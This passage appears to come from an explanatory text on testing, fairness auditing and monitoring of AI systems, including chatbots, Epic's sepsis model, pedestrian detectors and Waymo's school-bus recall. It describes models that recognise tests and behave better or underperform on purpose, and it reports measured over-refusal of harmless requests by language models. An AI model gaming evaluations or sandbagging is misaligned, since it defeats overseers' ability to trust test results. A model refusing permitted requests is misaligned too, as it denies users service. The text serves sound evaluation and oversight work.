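Some failures are too rare to show up in a test of any practical size, but a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day will eventually produce them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes two usual ways to estimate such risks. In importance sampling, testers include extra cases that are likely to cause failures, then give those cases less weight so that the estimate reflects ordinary use. The test with the broken laboratory feed was a simple version of this method. In extrapolation, testers measure how close the system comes to failing and extend the trend to estimate how often it will fail.

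In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extrapolation. A chatbot's replies vary at random, so a request that it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful reply once in 100,000 tries. The researchers estimated the probability p of a harmful reply for every request in a test set. In most experiments, they calculated p from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a specific harmful answer, so they didn't have to generate 100,000 replies.

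They then took the ten requests with the highest probabilities and converted each p to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reason to expect the highest scores to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fitted that line and extended it to much larger numbers. These invented figures follow such a line:

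| Number of requests | Highest probability of a harmful reply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A test that sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have found no harmful replies. According to the forecast, 100,000 requests will probably include one that gets a harmful reply one time in ten.

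Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes in their main comparison, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

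The forecast is useful as an early warning, but it is much weaker than a confidence bound. The line is based on ten requests, so a different test set could give a different forecast. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, and that attackers don't adapt to the chatbot's refusals. If the test set contains no near-failures of some kind, the line can't predict failures of that kind.

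Even if testing predicts that high-risk requests will be rare, a system with many users is likely to receive some. Suppose 99.99% of requests carry a risk below some danger threshold. A formula in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* puts the chance that at least one of 10,000 requests exceeds the threshold at 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### When a model recognises the test

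Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in normal use. A model might refuse harmful requests more reliably in a test, or do worse on a task that would reveal a dangerous ability.

Adding more prompts can't solve this problem, because recognizing the test once can affect all of the model's answers. Kaur argues that if the model settles on one way of behaving after it detects a test, all its answers together provide no more information than that choice does.

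A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe chatbot might recognise the test and behave well throughout. If the chance of this is 50%, an unsafe chatbot has at least a 50% chance of a clean result, so a clean result can at most halve the odds that the chatbot is unsafe, whether the test uses 500 prompts or 5 million. If the chance is 10%, a clean result can reduce the odds by at most a factor of ten.

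The rule of three bounds the failure rate only under test conditions, so it doesn't protect against a model that recognizes a test and behaves differently. Testers can make recognition less likely by using real requests and realistic surroundings, but they then need evidence that the model couldn't tell the test from real use. Failures that occur in a test still count in full. The invented sepsis alert can't recognize a test, because it only converts readings into a score and a test record contains the same readings as a live one.

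### Outside tests of a real sepsis model

Evaluations of Epic's sepsis model show how far a developer's results can differ from an outsider's. Most use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, published in March 2026, combined three studies of the first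 version and reported a similar AUC of 0.65.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores the model gave after a clinician had acted. Epic had not miscalculated, but its test measured how well the model predicted clinicians' actions, which is of little use to a hospital that wants to catch cases its staff miss.

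The second version has done better in three evaluations published in 2026:

| Evaluation | Hospital encounters | AUC, counting each encounter once |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | 0.86 |

Wong and colleagues also ran the first version on the same patients, and the second did better at every site. This is good evidence of a real improvement, but much weaker evidence of how well the alert would work at another hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more missed cases or false alarms than it expected. These four sites and Mass General Brigham had also tuned the model to their own patients, while Tufts had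 not.

The range in Dutta and colleagues' results comes from the definition of sepsis. They applied three common definitions to the same encounters and found between 2,366 and 5,832 cases. The AUC was highest, at 0.94, for the definition with the fewest cases. If a hospital wrote "at most 15% of sepsis cases" into its requirement without naming a definition, a system could pass or fail depending only on which definition was used.

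Excluding patients can also change the results. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The alert didn't help those patients, and if they count as misses, the threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught only 42% of all cases.

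The AUC also depends on how the alert works in practice. Tuttle and colleagues' AUC was 0.86 when they counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour. Many hospitals silence an alert for some hours after it goes off so that staff get fewer alerts. With an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been right. Testing the model without the silencing rule would not have revealed this last drop.

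An alert can have a good AUC for a group and still miss most of that group's cases. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the model missed a far larger share of cases among patients under 34 than among those over 69, even though its AUC was higher for the younger group (0.87 versus 0.75). It generally scored younger patients with sepsis above those without it, but most of those with sepsis still fell below the threshold that Epic recommended for initial testing. Wong and colleagues compared AUCs, typical scores and sepsis rates by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those associated with the sepsis rate. Those figures don't show how many cases the alert would miss in each group.

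## Checking whether safety measures protect every group

A safeguard can itself be unfair. Suppose the hypothetical hospital's chatbot has a filter to block abusive requests, and the developers test it on 9,500 requests aimed at group A and 500 aimed at group B. The filter blocks 99% of the requests aimed at A but only 60% of those aimed at B. Its overall rate of 97% looks good, but 200 of the 295 requests that get through are aimed at B.

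A filter can fail a group by letting through harmful text about the group or dangerous advice to its members, or by refusing harmless requests, such as a patient's question about taking medicine during a religious fast. A test that uses only harmful requests can't detect the second kind of failure, and a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Developers therefore need to test filters on both harmful and harmless requests for every group.

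### The same request about different groups

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, took 800 requests for demeaning text and left a blank for the target. They filled the blank with each of 41 groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every group appeared in the same 800 requests, so differences in wording can't explain differences in refusals.

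The models refused most often when the target was Mexican, transgender or Jewish. They refused least often for Americans, Canadians, French people, men, women and Taoists. The differences were too large to be chance in every model and for every type of group, except for gender in GPT-4o. Groups that face more discrimination mostly got more protection, but this does little to explain the low refusal rate for Taoists. When a request combined a rarely refused nationality or religion with a transgender identity, the refusal rate often rose significantly. Turning on Gemini's adjustable safety filter made little difference.

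Software sorted the replies into full refusals, partial refusals (the model complied but added a disclaimer) and full compliance. It agreed closely with human readers on full refusals but often confused the other two categories, so the full-refusal results are the most reliable. Because every request was harmful, the study can't show whether the well-protected groups also face more refusals of harmless requests.

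### Disguised requests

People who want harmful text often disguise their requests. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 43,961 disguised requests for hate speech against 16 groups, in English and Portuguese. They measured each model's defence rate, the share of these requests that failed to produce harmful text.

The defence rate differed between groups by up to 42 percentage points within a single model. In English, the largest models did at least 15 points better than average on requests about Black people, and 7 to 20 points worse on requests about people with physical disabilities. The models protected Mexicans well and Chinese people poorly, though both are frequent targets of xenophobia.

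Each group had about 2,000 requests per language, so chance explains little of the gaps between groups. Wording might explain more, because the researchers built each request around a hateful statement and used different statements for each group. If the statements about disabled people are subtler, they will be harder for models to recognise. The Portuguese results are some evidence against this explanation, because those statements came from a different collection and the groups still ranked in a similar order. However, the gaps were smaller in Portuguese. The advantage for Black people fell from 12.3 points to 4.9, and the disadvantage for disabled people fell from 8.1 to 4.1.

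Brito and colleagues think that models memorise which groups to protect, mostly groups that are prominent in American public debate, instead of learning a general idea of harm. That is plausible, but their tests looked only at the models' replies, not at the safety training that shaped them.

### Measuring both errors

Al Hasan and Biswas, whose two judges disagreed so much about harmful replies, measured both errors in their 21 models. These are some of the results on one set of test prompts:

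| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered with harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The two error rates had a correlation of −0.03 across all the models, so how often a model refuses harmless requests barely predicts how well it blocks harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures.

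Airavata also protected groups very unequally. On another set of prompts, it produced harmful text for 9.0% of the harmful requests about people with mental disabilities and 2.6% of those about Asian people. The figures for individual models don't support Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that models in general protect disabled people less well. Only Airavata had a clearly higher rate for a disability than for every other group. DeepSeek-R1 7B produced harmful text most often for requests about Jews (0.59%) and least often for those about mental disability (0.05%). Many of the other gaps are tiny. Llama 3.1 8B's rates of 0.19% for Jews and 0.04% for Muslims amount to roughly 18 and 4 harmful replies. Brito and colleagues did find weaker protection of disabled people, but it may appear mainly when someone disguises the request.

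Excessive refusal was a larger problem. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jews and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. An older Llama model refused a message that only expressed the author's pride in being Jewish. So safety measures can protect a group well against hate speech and still make it hard for its members to talk about their identity.

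### Why raw refusal rates mislead

It is tempting to compare how often a model refuses prompts about each group. This can create a gap where none exists, because some groups appear more often in toxic prompts. Suppose a model refuses 80% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. In the test set, 60% of the prompts about group A are toxic, but only 40% of those about group B. The raw refusal rates are then

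A: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%

B: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the test set. To remove it, Al Hasan and Biswas calculate what each group's refusal rate would be if its prompts had the same mix as the whole test set:

adjusted rate = Σ Pr(refusal | group, t) × Pr(t)

Here t is either toxic or harmless, and Pr(t) is its share of all prompts. If half of all prompts are toxic, both groups have an adjusted rate of 45%. The difference between the raw and adjusted rates is 7 points for A and −7 points for B. This difference measures how much the mix of prompts distorts the raw rate, so A's positive difference isn't evidence that the model overprotects A, although a caption in the audit describes positive differences that way.

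In the audit's group-by-group results, the correction is at most about 1.2 points, because the test set had similar shares of toxic and harmless prompts for each group. It could be much larger for messages from real users, where nobody has balanced those shares.

Even the adjusted rate can hide unequal treatment, because it adds correct refusals to mistaken ones. Suppose half the prompts about each group are toxic and half are harmless. If a model refuses 90% of the toxic prompts and none of the harmless ones about group A, but 70% of the toxic prompts and 20% of the harmless ones about group B, its adjusted rate is 45% for both groups, even though it makes more errors of both kinds for B. Developers should report separately, for each group, how often the model answers toxic prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones.

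### Stating an identity and writing in a dialect

Safeguards can also depend on who is asking. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to respond to 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user was a sales executive who said he was Black, white or Singaporean. In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Singapore English (Singlish) or standard English.

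One of the models, Qwen 3, never refused, so the results on refusals come only from Gemma 3 12B. Allowing for differences between prompts, Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. Those two instructions differed by only one word, so the gap is good evidence that the stated identity mattered.

"Refusal" is a misleading term here, however, because about 98% of the 1,743 replies in this category were what the researchers call soft refusals, such as asking the user for the full prompt. Gemma may often have responded this way because the sentence was unfinished, not because of safety concerns. Users still had to ask again, and some groups had to do so more often than others.

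Haq and Saldías also describe dialect as a way past the safeguards, since users who wrote in AAVE or Singlish got far fewer refusals than those who stated an identity. But so did users who wrote in standard English and stated none. Each version had about 2,200 replies, and the soft refusals were as follows:

| User | Soft refusals |
|---|---|
| States that he is Black | 630 |
| States that he is white or Singaporean (two versions combined) | 848 |
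| Writes in AAVE | 116 |
| Writes in standard English, states no identity | 95 |
| Writes in Singlish | 16 |

AAVE drew slightly more soft refusals than standard English, so most of the drop seems to come from leaving out the personal details. Singlish did better than either, but the researchers used only one phrasing for each dialect and didn't get it from native speakers. Replies to dialect users were also slightly more negative in tone than replies to users who stated the matching identity. All prompts were harmless, so the experiment doesn't show whether dialect helps people get dangerous answers.

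Pictures can trigger unequal refusals too. *VISTA* (2026) measured how often six models that accept images refused to answer questions about a pictured person. Qwen2-VL refused for 51% of Asian people and 35% of Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision for 65% of Asian people and 49% of Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, so a model can avoid this problem. None of these studies of language and image models tested the strongest systems of late 2026, whose rates may be quite different.

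### Pedestrians that cameras miss

A driverless car's safety depends partly on pedestrian detectors, programs that find people in camera images. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight of them on 8,311 street images. All eight did significantly worse on children than on adults, missing 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average.

The detectors' average miss rates were almost the same across skin tones, at 30.2% for lighter-skinned people and 29.7% for darker-skinned people. But three of the detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. An earlier study found lower precision for darker-skinned people in poor light, so the evidence on skin tone is mixed. The average gap between women and men was negligible by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

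Children look smaller in an image, and small figures are harder to detect. Li and colleagues didn't compare children with adults of the same apparent size, so we can't tell from their data how much of the detection gap is due to size. The cause makes no difference to the child's safety, but engineers need to know it to choose a fix. A sharper camera might solve a size problem, but they would need a different remedy if the detector was trained on too few images of children.

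Detectors also miss pedestrians more often in some postures, and size doesn't explain these gaps. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. At one common setting, the detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people whose legs were apart or bent. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the car and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. This is worrying because someone seen from the side is often crossing the road.

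Hidden body parts affected the miss rate more. The rate was 21.1 percentage points higher on average when a hip, knee or ankle was out of sight, as when someone stands behind a parked car. The increase was 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 4.7 points for part of the head.

The researchers then repeated the analysis using only figures more than 110 pixels tall, about half the total. The average gaps for posture and viewing angle changed by less than 1.5 points, and none reversed direction. The results for hidden body parts also held.

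These miss rates overstate the danger on the road because they count single images, while a car takes many images per second and may also use radar or laser sensors. If the camera misses a person in one image, it may easily detect them in the next. But if it missed them because of their posture or a hidden leg, it may miss them again.

### More data, weights and thresholds

Adding training examples about a poorly served group is the natural remedy, but examples about other groups can also help. Brito and colleagues retrained a small Llama model on pairs of replies, one harmful and one a refusal, to teach it to prefer the refusal. They left out every example about Native Americans, yet the model's defence rate for that group rose from 32% to 73%. They didn't test harmless requests, so the model may have learned to refuse too much.

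More data doesn't always help the groups that detectors miss more often. Three-quarters of the pedestrians in the European images had straight arms, yet detectors missed them more often than people with bent arms. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also gave a general-purpose detector extra training on pedestrian images. At the strictest setting, the gap between people with their legs apart and people with their legs together fell from 12.6 points to 6.8, but the gap between people seen from the side and people seen from behind grew from 7.7 points to 11.5. Developers who checked only the gap they were trying to fix would have missed the increase in the other.

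Collecting real data is slow, so some researchers generate synthetic data instead, such as images of lesions on darker skin for dermatology. Paxton and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computing power and doesn't guarantee realistic skin tones.

Developers can also give rare cases more weight in training. Paxton and colleagues measure how far the skin tone in each image is from that of the typical image in the dataset, estimate how common that distance is, and give more weight to images with rare tones. This method doesn't require anyone to assign patients to groups. In their experiments, several versions of it worked better than weighting by broad skin type.

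Weighting a small group's records more heavily adds no information. Suppose a hospital has 900 records from group A and 100 from group B, and counts each B record nine times. Both groups then have equal influence, but an average computed from the weighted records is only about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted records. A few unusual B patients can also have a large effect on the model.

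A simpler remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group without changing the model. Suppose the sepsis alert covers 4,000 patients in group B, of whom 200 develop sepsis. A lower threshold for B cuts its miss rate from 12% to 10% and raises its false alarm rate from 20% to 25%. The alert then catches 4 more cases and raises 190 more false alarms. Separate thresholds also require the hospital to know each patient's group at the time of the alert. A chatbot usually doesn't know a user's group, and guessing it from dialect would create new ways to treat people unfairly.

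### Equality by serving everyone worse

All these remedies aim to help the worse-served group, but a developer can also close a gap by harming the better-served one. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They object to harming one group just to equalise two numbers, without helping the other. In medicine, that means missing more illnesses in one group without detecting more in the other.

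Three of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested show how much the choice of rule matters:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 points |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 points |

CSP has the smallest gap of all eight detectors, but it misses nearly twice as many children as the other two in the table. A carmaker that cared only about equality would choose CSP and put more children and adults at risk.

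The same problem arises with results on language models. Brito and colleagues warn that larger models have wider gaps between groups. In the Qwen family, the defence rate rose from 2% in a small model to 16% in a large one, while the rate reached only 7% for mental disability and 8% for physical disability. But the small model treated groups almost equally because it protected hardly anyone, and its rates were so close together that the large model must have protected disabled people better too.

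Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard that every group must meet, such as a maximum miss rate. A developer can then comply only by improving the service for groups below the standard. Another rule, called maximin, is to choose the system that is best for the worst-off group. A developer following it would choose Faster R-CNN from the table, since children fare worst with every detector and Faster R-CNN misses the fewest of them. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that someone must still decide which quantity a minimum standard should apply to. For a chatbot, the standard would have to cover both harmful replies and refusals of harmless requests.

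A minimum standard gives developers no reason to keep improving the service for the worst-off group once every group meets it. Maximin always gives them a reason, but it can require large losses for everyone else to achieve a tiny gain for that group. Neither rule limits the gap between groups, which may matter even when everyone is fairly safe. For example, people in group B may reasonably distrust a hospital whose alert misses 14% of their cases but only 2% of everyone else's. The case for equality is also stronger in hiring than in medicine, because in hiring one applicant's gain is another's loss.

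The invented hospital's requirements permit levelling down. Suppose an alert misses 8% of cases in group A and 14% in group B. The 6-point gap is one point over the limit. The developers could raise the threshold for group A until the alert missed 10% of that group's cases. The gap would fall to 4 points, and the overall miss rate would rise from 9.2% to 10.8%, well below the 15% limit. The alert would then meet both limits but catch no more cases in group B than before.

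A third limit, capping each group's miss rate at 15%, would not prevent that trick, but it would ensure that group B gets acceptable service however the developers close the gap. It is also easier to prove that the alert meets this limit. In the earlier test, the alert missed 24 of 200 cases in group B. With δ at 0.05 and the normal approximation, the upper bound on B's miss rate is 15.8%, so the alert would narrowly fail. At the same observed rate, it would pass with about 320 cases from group B, compared with about 480 for the limit on the gap.

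## Monitoring the system in use and responding to failures

Once the hypothetical hospital switches on its sepsis alert, the miss rates measured in testing start to go out of date as new kinds of patients arrive, staff change their habits and the laboratory replaces its equipment. The hospital has to notice when the alert gets worse, and it should decide in advance how it will respond.

### What to record

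Each time the software computes a score, it should record the time, its own version number, the readings it used, any readings that were missing, and whether the alert went off. Staff add what they did in response and, later, whether the patient had sepsis. Investigators need the version and the readings to rerun a missed case and find out why the alert did not go off. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. It recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent uses, and give them to investigators on request.

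The developers then compare current patients with those in the release test to detect distribution shift. Changes in the inputs can be detected earliest, because every patient provides input data and only a few develop sepsis. Suppose group B has 400 patients a month, of whom 20 develop sepsis. The share of group B's patients under 50 was 30% at release and rises to 40% after a maternity unit opens. With 400 patients, that share rarely varies by more than 5 points by chance, so one month of data is enough to detect the change. If the new patients raise group B's miss rate from 12% to 16%, the hospital would need more than two years of sepsis cases to detect the increase reliably.

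A shift in the inputs doesn't prove that the alert has got worse, since it may work just as well for the new patients. The alert can also get worse while the inputs look the same, for instance if a new infection produces milder readings. In a large hospital, even a trivial shift will be statistically significant. The developers should therefore set the alarm to go off only when a shift is large enough to matter, and check that chance alone would rarely produce a shift of that size.

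### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Blood cultures take days, and a doctor's review of a sample of stays may take weeks, so the hospital can compute miss rates only for patients who arrived some time ago. The records also leave out cases that staff prevented by acting on the alert, which is a harder problem.

Suppose 100 patients in each group would develop sepsis without early treatment. The alert misses 10 in group A and 12 in group B. Staff respond quickly to alerts in group A and prevent 30 cases, but they prevent only 10 in group B. The hospital's records then contain 70 cases from A and 90 from B:

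A: 10/70 = 14.3% missed

B: 12/90 = 13.3% missed

The records make group B look slightly better served, even though the alert misses more of the group's cases and staff respond more slowly to the group's alerts. Both measured rates are also higher than the true rates, so an alert that meets its limit could appear to exceed it.

Doctors can reduce this error by reviewing a sample of patients treated after an alert and judging who would probably have developed sepsis without treatment, though these judgements will be uncertain. Withholding a random share of alerts would give the hospital a more reliable estimate, but few ethics committees would allow that for an alert that seems to work. The hospital should at least record how quickly staff respond in each group, which it can measure directly.

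### Looking every month

Suppose the true gap between the groups is exactly at the limit of 5 points, and the hospital tests each month's cases with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each month's separately, lowers this figure because each test reuses earlier data. But the chance still grows with every test and would eventually reach 100%.

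Some statistical methods stay valid however often one looks. One of them works like a series of bets against the claim that the alert is within its limit. The developers pair each new sepsis case from group B with one from group A. Let D be 1 if the alert missed only the B patient, −1 if it missed only the A patient, and 0 otherwise, so that the average of D is the gap in miss rates. A score starts at 1, and after each pair the developers multiply it by

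1 + 0.4 × (D − 0.05)

Here 0.05 is the limit on the gap and 0.4 is the size of the bet, which the developers choose in advance. The multiplier is 1.38 when the alert misses only the B patient, 0.58 when it misses only the A patient, and 0.98 otherwise. If the true gap is 5 points or less, the multiplier averages 1 or less, so the score does not tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. The hospital can therefore check the score every day and raise an alarm if it reaches 20.

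These invented results come from 20 pairs a month:

| Month | Only B patient missed | Only A patient missed | Other pairs | Score at end of month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 53.3 |

The score passes 20 during the fourth month. If the alert's true miss rate is 10% in group A and 35% in group B, the alarm will typically take about 56 pairs, or three months. If the rate in B is 25%, it will take about 170 pairs, or more than eight months. Group A has four times as many cases, so the developers could compare each B patient with the average of four A patients, which would reduce the number of B patients needed from 170 to about 120. Group B would still get a much worse service than the hospital promised for six months. A low score during that time may only mean that there have been too few cases.

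The method also responds slowly to a fault that appears after the system has worked well for a long time. With a true gap of 2 points, the score would typically fall below one-millionth in two years, and it would take a long time to rise again after a sudden fault. The developers can reset the score to 1 whenever it falls lower. This removes the 5% limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm, but if they raise the alarm level to 1,000, false alarms will be at least 1,000 pairs apart on average, or about four years. A 35% miss rate in group B would then take about six months to detect instead of three.

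### Who can stop the alert

The hospital should decide what each alarm leads to before the first one goes off, when nobody is yet defending a decision. Its plan might look like this:

| Signal | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| No laboratory results for 30 minutes | Page a nurse and switch to a checklist | The software, automatically |
| A 10-point shift in either group's age mix | Review recent missed cases within a week | The developers |
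| The score for the gap reaches 20 | Nurses examine all group B patients every four hours | The head nurse |
| A patient dies after the alert stayed silent | Keep all records, investigate, and stop the alert if the fault could recur | The patient safety officer |

Stopping a moderately faulty alert can be less safe than leaving it on, because staff working without it may miss more cases than it does. The plan therefore includes extra checks to use while the alert keeps running. The person who can stop the alert shouldn't be responsible for its budget.

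### Fairness shields

These alarms go off only after the alert has failed some patients. Fairness shields act earlier by overriding individual decisions. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) designed shields that keep the gap between two groups within a limit over a set number of decisions. The shield doesn't need access to the model's workings. For each person, it receives the group, the model's recommendation and the cost of changing it, and makes the final decision.

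Suppose the invented hospital considers 20 patients for a follow-up programme, and the shares it accepts from groups A and B may differ by at most 10 percentage points. After 19 patients, it has accepted 5 of 10 from A and 3 of 9 from B. If the last patient is from B, the shield can accept them and reduce the gap to 10 points. If the last patient is from A, the gap will be at least 12 points whatever the shield does. The shield therefore has to act earlier to avoid this position. If it had accepted 4 of the 9 B patients, it could have met the limit whichever group the last patient came from.

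The algorithm finds such positions by working backwards from the end. A final position has a cost of zero if the gap is within the limit and an infinite cost if it isn't. For every earlier position, the expected cost v is

v = average, over the possible next patients, of the smaller of:

- v after following the model
- v after overriding the model, plus the cost of the override

At each step the shield chooses the option that it expects to need fewer overrides, and it never enters a position from which the gap could end above the limit. For demographic parity, the calculation tracks only four counts, the numbers seen and accepted in each group, and it took about a second for 100 decisions. It also uses an estimate of how often each kind of patient and recommendation will occur. If that estimate is wrong, the shield may make more overrides than necessary, but the gap will still end within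 the limit.

Cano and colleagues tested shields on four datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. Without a shield, the models broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. With a shield, they never did, as the construction guarantees. Some of the demographic parity violations were probably due to chance. If a model accepts half of each group on average and decides on 50 people from each, the acceptance rates will differ by more than 10 percentage points about 27% of the time. The shield corrects chance gaps along with real ones, so it will sometimes override a model that isn't biased.

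With a 10-point limit, the loss of accuracy was below 9% in all the demographic parity tests, but above 50% for equal opportunity on the German credit data.

A shield that starts afresh each month can be fair every month but unfair over the year. Suppose it accepts 10% of both groups in a month with 10 A and 90 B patients, and 50% of both in a month with 90 A and 10 B patients. Over the two months, it accepts 46% of A and 14% of B. In simulations of ten periods, shields that started afresh each period kept the overall gap within the demographic parity limit in about 96% of runs. Shields that took earlier decisions into account did so in every run, though their guarantee holds only if enough people from each group appear. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) describes a newer kind that applies one limit throughout (15 percentage points in the paper's group tests) and a stricter one in the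 long run (7.5 points).

Shields suit the follow-up programme better than the sepsis alert. To equalise miss rates, a shield must receive confirmation soon after each decision of whether the patient had sepsis, but the hospital may not know for weeks. Cano Córdoba has built safety shields that tolerate delayed observations, but for simulated driving, where the delays are much shorter. A fairness shield could also level down, closing the gap in miss rates by suppressing correct alerts for group A.

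### Handing over to a person or a simpler system

A system can also leave a decision to someone else. The alert could send a nurse to any patient whose score is just below the threshold. This helps only if the nurse arrives in time and judges those patients better than the alert does. It could also create a new inequality. If the developers had few B patients to learn from, more B patients may have borderline scores and have to wait for a nurse.

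When the laboratory feed breaks, the hospital falls back on a checklist of temperature, pulse and breathing rate, which needs no laboratory results. The developers should test the checklist on each group too, because patients depend on it whenever the feed is down.

Human review often protects people less than a simple calculation suggests. If the alert misses 12% of cases and nurses on their rounds miss 30%, together they miss only 3.6%, provided their errors are independent. But nurses may check less carefully when the alert is silent. If they overlook 80% of the cases the alert misses, the combined miss rate rises to 9.6%. Staff can also ignore a system's warnings, as staff at one health system mostly did with Epic's model. Cano and colleagues suggest that where people make the final decision, a shield could correct the AI's advice before they see it, but the fairness guarantee would then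 cover only the advice.

A reviewer can also turn a safe action into a dangerous one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes such a case. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The taxi then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. One wrong answer doesn't show how often remote assistants are wrong, but Waymo could have required the car to wait until its own cameras no longer detected the stop arms, whatever the assistant said.

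### Waymo and the school buses

The January incident was one of a series that had begun the previous autumn. Waymo explained the original fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on.

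The software reached most of Waymo's cars in mid-September, and field monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rising number of these events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee approved an urgent fix, which Waymo installed between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. It reported 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

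Average figures would hardly have revealed the problem. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so the cars covered roughly 14 million miles in the seven weeks in which they received those citations, or 1.2 million miles per citation. A Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. That could be true even if the cars were creating a new danger for children at school buses, so a developer has to monitor such situations separately.

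Waymo was less willing to limit the risk while it worked on the fault. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations and asked the company not to operate during school pick-up and drop-off. NHTSA asked Waymo in a letter whether it had complied. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said it would not suspend service and believed its fixes were sufficient. In a different recall, over closed freeway construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving until a fix was ready, according to NHTSA.

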